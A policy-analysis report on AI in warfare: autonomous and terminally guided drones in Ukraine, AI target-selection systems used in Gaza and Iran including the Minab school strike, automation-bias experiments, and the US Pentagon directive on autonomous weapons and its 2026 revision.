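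Even so, a large improvement is plausible, because losing video in the final seconds is a common cause of failure. A DroneXL headline in January 2026 gave a similar figure, a 70 per cent "kill rate" for drones backed by Schmidt, but that figure may come from the manufacturer, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

There is even less evidence about the effect on the war. RSIS reports that outside analysts assessed 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, and that Russia had a net loss of territory that month for the first time in years. The timing is consistent with a successful campaign but also with other explanations, and the 130 strikes are only the part of the campaign that outsiders could assess.

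### How many drones carry the software

Neither side seems to have published what share of its drones had terminal guidance or target recognition in 2026, though counts exist for some individual systems.

| System | Number | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 | 10,000 | CSIS |
| Underdog modules sent to Ukrainian units | More than 50,000 by January 2026 | The maker, in DroneXL |
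| Bumblebees sent to Ukraine | Tens of thousands by April 2026 | A source close to the maker, in Janes |
| Molniya-2 launches by Russia | About 2,200 in September 2025 | Russian press, in Bondar |
| Lancet launches by Russia | About 400 in September 2025 | Russian press, in Bondar |

The Underdogs and Bumblebees together probably number between 70,000 and 140,000, which would be a lot for most armies but is a small share of the drones in this war. Ukraine's forces were due to receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts Ukrainian output of all types at no fewer than 4 million in 2025, with 7 million planned for 2026. Even if all the Underdogs and Bumblebees had arrived in 2025, they would have equalled only about two to four per cent of that year's production.

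The true share is higher, because this leaves out the Hornet and the products of other suppliers, such as The Fourth Law, but it may still be well below what Ukraine hoped for. Bondar estimated in early 2025 that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought that year, up from 0.5 per cent (Breaking Defense, 2025). No later source confirms that Ukraine reached this target. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, found that both sides were adding machine learning to new drones for navigation and terminal guidance, but thought that neither was yet using AI drones at scale. The later shift to drones controlled by fibre-optic cable has probably reduced demand for AI guidance at short range.

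Russia's share is even harder to estimate. Bondar writes that every mass-produced Molniya now has basic AI functions, which would make terminal guidance normal for that type. But Russia's FPV drones are far more numerous. Ukraine's General Staff expected Russia to make more than 7 million of them in 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026), but it did not say how many would have guidance software.

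### Civilian harm and mistaken strikes

None of these figures shows how often guided drones hit the wrong target. Ukraine has the most detailed count of strikes. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* reports 819,737 in 2025, each confirmed by drone video. This total does not separate guided from piloted drones. It also counts only successes, and a unit that had hit a civilian vehicle would have little reason to submit the video.

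Injury figures also don't show whether a person or software steered the drone at the end of its flight. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert, cited data from a medical facility near the city of Pokrovsk that attributed 70 per cent of injuries among soldiers and civilians combined to FPV drone attacks along highways. The Institute for the Study of War, which relayed the figure in 2025, notes that he did not identify the facility.

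The V2U is the only system here that a published study both describes as fully autonomous and links to civilian casualties. Bondar writes that Russia has continued to develop and deploy it despite these casualties, but she gives no total. She also writes that the drone's software recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion, without sorting them by meaning. If she is right, the drone would have no means of telling an army truck from a delivery van, which could explain how such casualties occur. However, her account seems inconsistent with the use of YOLOv5, which normally assigns each object to a category.

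A higher hit rate could reduce harm to civilians, since one accurate drone replaces several that might crash anywhere. It could also increase harm if the software locks on to the wrong object, because the drone would be more likely to hit it. Human pilots misidentify targets too, and sometimes attack civilians on purpose. Investigators would need to compare mistaken strikes per attack by guided and piloted drones to find out which effect is larger, but neither army has released those figures.

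### Is full autonomy already common?

Some descriptions of the Russia–Ukraine war suggest that autonomous weapons are already in use there. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that autonomous weapons "are now being deployed to the battlefield, for example in Ukraine". *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article in an AI newsletter, called swarms of drones that coordinate among themselves "a battlefield staple" in the war.

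Calling swarms a "staple" seems too strong without a count of missions. In March 2025, CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine, though their use has probably grown since. Software from the company Swarmer lets a small group of drones decide which of them attacks first and when. This is a different task from choosing the target, which a person can do beforehand. On the Russian side, Bondar found no evidence that the company Kronshtadt had ever fielded the swarms it had been advertising since 2021.

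Stop Killer Robots makes the more modest claim that such weapons exist on the battlefield, and the V2U is evidence for it. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that activists said drones able to strike independently had appeared "in some select instances" but had not been widely rolled out. The activists' statement carries some weight because they are campaigning for urgent action and would gain from describing the weapons as widespread.

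*Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and a constant link"), a September 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets but can't yet fully replace the operator. Kakissis reports President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, which implies he did not think it generally did so in October 2026.

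In 2025 Bondar told GZERO Media (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*) that "killer robots" had not reached the battlefield. A year later she thought Russia had probably fielded one. She changed her assessment mainly because of a single Russian drone, and she still describes most Russian systems as piloted or supervised.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, has reported one test in which fully autonomous drones killed soldiers. Small Wars Journal calls it a one-off and says that Ukraine's rules currently prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed. It is uncertain how firm the rules are. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy, and the defence ministry's public account of middle strike describes something very close to what the rules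 supposedly forbid.

Terminal guidance now seems ordinary in this war, while strikes on targets that no human chose seem to happen but are probably rare. The main reason to doubt that they are rare is middle strike. If Ukrainian crews often let these drones pick launchers or trucks without approval, there could already have been hundreds or thousands of such strikes, and outsiders would have trouble telling. A later section considers whether particular drones would meet the description that governments adopted in September 2026.

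### The spread beyond Ukraine

Most of what goes into these drones is easy to obtain. Bondar examined data on 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and found that, despite years of sanctions, American companies had supplied more than half, mostly commercial electronics. Their share was 69 per cent for memory, 57 per cent for processors and 38 per cent for sensors. Ukrainian developers also start from free, publicly available vision software. Encrypting the finished program is one of the few obstacles to copying. According to CSIS, an enemy can reproduce a captured drone's hardware within weeks, but needs much longer to reproduce protected software.

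The United States supplies the Hornet and has recently started using it. American soldiers began training on the drone in May 2026, according to Militarnyi, and Defence Blog's *U.S. Army deploys combat-proven Hornet strike drone* shows it at exercises in Poland and Lithuania. Ukraine had used it in combat for about a year before the US Army started training with it, which is unusual for an American weapon. The developer offers it as a cheap alternative to mortar shells, for use against groups of soldiers, unarmoured vehicles and fuel stores.

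Israel was exporting drones that choose their own targets long before this war. It has sold the Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and China has since shown a very similar drone, the ASN-301. Both react to radar signals, which are much easier to recognise than trucks on camera. Turkey's Kargu is closer to Ukraine's drones. It is guided by camera, and its manufacturer, STM, which exports it, says that an operator controls every attack. South Korea is better known for the SGR-A1, a sentry gun developed for its border with North Korea, than for drones. The gun can detect people and has an automatic mode, although South Korean officials have said that a soldier decides whether to fire.

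The systems these countries sell therefore vary a good deal, and few have a public combat record comparable to that of the drones in Ukraine. Buyers may also use them in ways the seller didn't intend, particularly where human approval is only a software setting.

Journalists have listed Sudan's war among those in which fighters have used AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons. Both the army and the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it is fighting, have attack drones. The available accounts mostly describe piloted aircraft and one-way drones sent to fixed coordinates, and do not establish that any drone there selected its own target.

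There is no well-documented case of an armed group elsewhere using a drone that searched for targets itself. The Houthis in Yemen have launched long-range drones at preset coordinates, and Mexican cartels and jihadist groups in the Sahel have attacked with small piloted drones. But a group that already flies FPV drones would face few technical obstacles, because terminal guidance comes as a module that fits on an ordinary drone. A group that cares little about hitting the wrong people could also tolerate recognition software too unreliable for most armies.

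## AI target selection in Gaza and Iran

Software can select targets without being part of a weapon. A decision-support system sorts through intelligence and proposes people or places to attack, and officers approve or reject each proposal before any attack. Israel has used such systems in Gaza, and the United States used one in its strikes on Iran in 2026. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude these systems because a person makes the final decision, though critics say this decision can become a formality.

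### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Their journalist, Yuval Abraham, relied on anonymous intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) cautioned that the officers' claims were unverified.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* describes a system meant to mark every suspected member of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, however junior. The system scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war, it flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

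Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the scores into a list, and a lower cut-off yields more names and usually more mistakes. According to Abraham's sources, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. For 37,000 people, that would mean about 3,700 errors, although the true figure depends on who counts as a militant and whether the army measured the rate at the cut-off it actually used.

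In a passage Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source said officers often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was a man. This check would catch a woman the system had flagged by mistake, but not a male teacher or aid worker. At that speed, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

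The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings as targets. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory" because it generated targets almost automatically, according to an earlier +972 report summarised by The Conversation. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when somebody on Lavender's list came home, often to his family. If this is true, it greatly affected proportionality, because bombing a man's home at night is likely to kill his relatives too.

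In 2021, before the war in Gaza, an author using a pen name published a book arguing for a machine that could process huge amounts of data and produce thousands of potential targets. +972 Magazine identified the author as the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200.

The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and described its software as information-management tools for analysts, according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. But in its statement to CNN, the military did not deny that Lavender exists, Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI*. Both sides could be describing the same software if Lavender scored people and analysts formally decided who was an operative. They would then disagree mainly about how much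 work the analysts did.

Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the well-known claim that officers had only seconds to decide was "likely incorrect", and that the way the army used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. They say this in a footnote and give no other figure for the time spent. Even if they are right, this wouldn't necessarily clear the army, because longer reviews might have changed little if commanders accepted a one-in-ten error rate as a matter of policy.

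### AI in the strikes on Iran

The United States' use of AI against Iran is less disputed, because officials have described it in public. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) explains that the Pentagon relied on the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a project to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage. It now combines radar signals, satellite images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Once a commander picks a target, the software suggests which unit should attack it, from which direction and with which munition. In late 2024 it gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which let officers generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

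Before the war, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to do the work of a targeting cell that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, according to Kahn and colleagues.

The White House said on 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign, or about 340 a day, which is one every four minutes. This rate does not show how long officers spent on each target, since many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared some of the strikes years earlier. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI tools sift through data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

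The accuracy of Maven's recommendations is unclear. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which the system identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the system's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are too old to be a reliable guide to the version used in Iran. They also measure how well software recognises objects in images, and the worst known mistake of the campaign seems to have had a different cause.

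### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead. Livingstone (2026) writes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

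American intelligence agencies apparently never updated their records to show the wall. By 11 March a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, and officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the probable cause was an intelligence error. Other officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and blamed human error.

Later reporting describes a larger role for the software. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and that Maven then included it in its recommended targets for the first day. They said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. These accounts are compatible because people failed to update a record,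 software carried the old label into a target list, and people approved the list.

The military may have had chances to catch the mistake. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, a technology site, reports that the military also missed a note saying the site was a school. If CNN's sources are right, people disregarded a correct computer warning, which is the opposite of trusting a machine too much.

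A slower process without AI might have led to the same mistake, because the analysts would have started from the same record, but it might also have given someone time to check a recent satellite image. The published accounts don't show which would have happened.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March (Michigan Public, 2026) but has said little. Central Command received the findings in April, and an official told CNN that failures going back years had caused the later delay (CNN, carried by KEYT). In May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The Associated Press (2026) found in July that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, and Bloomberg had reported that senior officials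 planned to wait until after the November elections to release them.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House had said in April that all 13,000 targets were legitimate. Critics have also blamed reliance on AI for damage to other civilian sites in Iran, but Klare does not trace the damage at any of those sites to Maven.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

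### When approval is a formality

The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes these systems because a person approves the target before the attack. The draft rules discussed in Geneva in 2026 covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention (Reuters, 2026), whereas a decision-support system at most identifies and selects them. Abraham's sources described officers authorising each bombing in Gaza. In Minab, the missiles hit a place that people had put on a target list. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab, and no published account contradicts him.

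Under this distinction, the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles at sea while its crew watches, counts as an autonomous weapon, but Lavender does not, even if officers spent 20 seconds reviewing each name. A supervised weapon fires unless a person stops it, while a person must approve a decision-support system's recommendation before anyone acts on it. If the person always approves, the difference hardly matters to the people under attack.

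Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, warned during the Iran war that human approval "could end up just being a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output.

### Should the same rules apply?

The main argument for treating these systems like autonomous weapons is that the danger comes from attacking without a proper check, wherever the software runs. A treaty that covered only software inside weapons would also be fairly easy to avoid, because an army could move target selection to a computer at headquarters and have an officer click "approve" for each strike. The scale matters too, since Lavender's 37,000 names and the 13,000 targets in Iran far exceed the documented strikes by drones that chose their own targets.

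Even so, Stop Killer Robots, the best-known campaign for a treaty, has not demanded this. In August 2026 it cited reports of harm from military AI in Iran and Gaza as a cause of growing public alarm, but it asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would probably not have applied to either case.

One objection to regulating decision-support systems is that the category is too broad. Kahn and colleagues define it to include any algorithm whose suggestions an expert can accept or reject, which covers software that plans supply routes or suggests which of the wounded to treat first. A treaty could cover only programs that nominate targets, but a radar display that highlights an approaching aircraft arguably does that too. Russia and the United States already oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons, and they would presumably oppose broader rules even more strongly.

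Opponents can also point out that the law already requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, whether the name came from an informer or a program. An officer who approves the bombing of a house after 20 seconds, with no military reason for the hurry, may therefore have already broken the law. On this view, the problem is a lack of enforcement. But enforcement is difficult when outsiders can't see what was on the officer's screen, and nearly eight months after Minab the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

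A third objection is that restrictions could lead to more deaths if AI makes targeting more accurate. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts think an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps could flag a suspicious site for human review. Such a check might well have flagged a school that had been separate from the base for about a decade. Whether civilians benefit depends on whether an army uses the time it saves to check each target or to strike more targets.

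The reported failures in both wars were largely in the procedures that set how certain the system had to be, how old the data could be, and who had to check it. Rules on these points would address the failures more directly than a wider definition of a weapon. They could also apply to target lists that people draw up by hand, which would avoid arguments about what counts as AI.

### Experiments on automation bias

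Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of Patriot air-defence batteries, whose automated tracking and identification failed twice in 2003. Three people died, partly because crews used the automatic settings by default. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

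Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

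In most rounds, participants answered, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the recommendation was right. In about one in nine rounds, chosen at random, participants got no recommendation and their first answer was final.

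Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. With AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with some background, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People who had done badly during practice switched more often. Advice described as well tested was more persuasive, whether it came from a person or an AI.

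The curve is suggestive, but it measures switching, and switching after correct advice doesn't show bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than a coin toss, so many had good reason to take advice. The right-hand end of the curve is based on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

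| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets therefore followed wrong advice about half as often as the civilians. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, and changed their answers nearly twice as often when it had been tested extensively.

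The last row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But their count of 516 rounds for the cadets is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Keeping a correct answer that the software has confirmed is not algorithm aversion, so the true rate is probably much lower.

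The researchers suggest that training may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task when practising, scoring 77 per cent against the civilians' 52, and their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. However, the civilians answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

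### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

These experiments show that people sometimes abandon a correct judgement because a machine's advice contradicts it, and that some groups do this more often than others. They can't show how often it happens in a military headquarters. Participants made their own judgement before they saw the advice. An officer with a list from Lavender or Maven sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent opinion, which probably makes the officer more likely to rely on the machine.

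The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, whereas a system that armies keep in service is presumably right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one, such as a school listed as a target.

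Other differences suggest the opposite. Several analysts and a lawyer may review a real target, and everyone involved knows that people could die. Survey participants had seconds to decide and nothing at stake, though the cadets earned a small amount of course credit.

The experiments also tested individuals, while the allegations about Gaza and Minab mostly concern organisations. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between the two. If standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than they should, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and training staff to be sceptical may not help much. The experiments also did not test errors of omission, in which nobody acts because the system raised no alarm. Participants could check the aircraft against a guide, but an approver with only an outdated record has nothing to check it against.

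Neither study used a language model, which can generate written arguments for its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They propose repeating their experiment with serving officers later in their careers. The US military has already used a language model to rank real targets, so it would be useful to give some of those officers one that generates arguments for a wrong target.

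## United States policy: Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The United States has the most detailed national policy on autonomous weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09. It lets the armed forces develop and use these weapons, subject to testing rules and, for some types, the approval of three senior officials. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another update within 90 days, but as of 5 December 2026 the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

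### What the directive counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that operators can watch and stop, which the directive calls "operator-supervised", such as the Phalanx gun.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon matches the one given earlier but is more detailed about the software. The software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to its target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

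The directive partly answers how large a group an operator can select before the weapon becomes autonomous. Its "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Three tanks on a bridge therefore qualify, but any tank in a map square does not. The definition sets no limit on numbers or distance, so a column of 60 vehicles spread along a road could arguably be one group.

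The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons also depends on how crews use them. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch and hit the first suitable object their sensor detects. These count as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the sensor switches on. A crew that fired the same missile over a hill without knowing what was there would be using it as an autonomous weapon.

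The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems. Maven, the software that proposed targets in Iran, presumably does not count as a weapon because it fires nothing itself. If so, the review described below would not have covered the software that put the school in Minab on a target list.

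### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A US government white paper of August 2018 described it as a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

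The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that the standard requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A person does not have to approve each target. For example, an officer could meet the standard by sending a drone to search an empty stretch of desert for rocket launchers for 20 minutes, even without seeing the launcher it strikes. Sending the same drone over a town might not meet the standard.

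A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS, for its June 2026 report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which defines autonomous weapons as those that work without an operator after activation and sets out how to get them approved. The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch, but a person also decides to launch the Harpy, which then attacks without an operator.

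The flexibility has a practical justification, since a gun defending a ship against missiles can't wait for the deliberation that a planned strike allows. But a standard without a minimum is very hard to fail. Two officials could disagree about whether a drone meets it and be unable to resolve the disagreement by consulting the text.

### The testing rules

The directive is more specific about testing. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. It must complete its attacks within the period and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A drone that has lost its link can't get that input, so it would have to stop. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour.

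The directive also requires the weapon's controls to show trained operators what the system is doing, which actions they must perform and how to switch functions on and off. Before certifying operators, the military services must train them in the weapon's limits, including how an enemy might exploit those limits.

Testing continues after a weapon enters service. When programmers change the software, testers must check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features, and any new mode of operation needs its own tests. For weapons that use AI, the tests must confirm that programmers can quickly retrain or correct the software. NOTUS reported that the directive lacks testing protocols for AI, but this is true only of AI outside weapons.

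The rules set no numerical limit on errors. In the directive's glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not reducing risk as far as possible. The result therefore depends heavily on the testers, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting the budget of its main operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

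### The senior review, step by step

A military service that wants to develop or field an autonomous weapon must first work out whether it needs senior approval. The directive provides a flowchart for this, and a working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously
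- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that they target only objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming

All other systems need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development starts only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design. Fielding means putting the weapon into operational use, and excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

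| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow for it |
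| Failures | The design reduces their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed reliability and shown that programmers can correct the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

All three officials must agree at each stage, so any one of them can block a weapon. Before agreeing, they also check that its design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

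A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", which matters for drones because an army may want to change their recognition software every week as it learns from the fighting.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials in the table may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Earlier acts require it to report to Congress each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

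The Phalanx is exempt from the review when it defends a crewed ship against missiles. A drone with terminal guidance is also exempt if it strikes only what its pilot has marked. A Hornet would be exempt if an operator had to approve each target, but not if the military also intended it to choose targets when the connection failed. A Harpy would need approval because nobody supervises it after launch. A sentry gun that fired at people by itself would need approval even if a soldier supervised it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons apply only when the targets are objects.

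The directive does not ban any class of weapon. The US military could field a drone that searched for people and killed them without supervision if three officials approved it or the deputy secretary granted a waiver, although the law of armed conflict would still apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that news reports have often got this wrong.

Little is known about how the review works in practice. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Few weapons may have needed approval in the early years because the exemptions cover so much, or the Pentagon may have kept the reviews secret. Either way, outsiders can't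 tell whether the officials have ever rejected a weapon.

### The versions of 2012 and 2023

The first version, dated 21 November 2012, contained the present definition with one small difference. It referred to intervention by "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, while the 2023 text has only "an operator". The change has no obvious effect, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

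The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, Breaking Defense reported. It added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, the flowchart and the working group. Experts and advocates told the site that the revision imposed no major new limits and turned a vague review process into one that officials could follow. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, called the revision its first major update.

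Human Rights Watch welcomed the evidence that the Pentagon took the subject seriously, but considered the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems. It wanted some weapons ruled out altogether. The revision instead clarified the review procedure, which makes it easier both to examine a weapon properly and to get it approved.

### The order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the directive after that.

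The deadline was 3 September. On 26 September The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was still revising the directive and that the government had not released a new version, according to Tan Jingjing's (2026) article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons"). No later version seems to be public, so nobody outside the government can say what the revision will change. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, which might contain some of the new rules.

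The memorandum says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI, and it tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. A drone that searches for targets without a radio link would have difficulty meeting that definition. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment", so it gives the Pentagon no instruction to keep or drop the directive's central standard.

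The memorandum keeps accountability for AI within the military chain of command and gives outside regulators no role, according to an introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations. It followed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction in January that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which led to a dispute between the Pentagon and the company Anthropic. The Arms Control Association read the January instruction as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

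### Should the directive be looser or stricter?

Supporters of a faster process point to America's rivals. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months, and that policymakers have to consider what adversaries will introduce. The review might also become a bottleneck if three officials have to examine hundreds of types of drone. But the memorandum gives no example of a weapon that the review has delayed.

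CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Kateryna Bondar wrote with Matt Mande after the order of June 2026, argues that the United States must start experimenting with autonomy now because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. Bondar and Mande want the experiments to take place in training and exercises, which do not count as fielding, so the directive would not require the second approval for them. They are inconsistent about Russia, writing first that no one has fielded true autonomy from start to finish and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

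They also want the directive's definition to include any software agent that can select and engage targets without an operator, because they think the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands many drones at once. This would close a gap if command software began ordering strikes by itself, but it would probably not have covered Maven in Iran, where people approved the targets.

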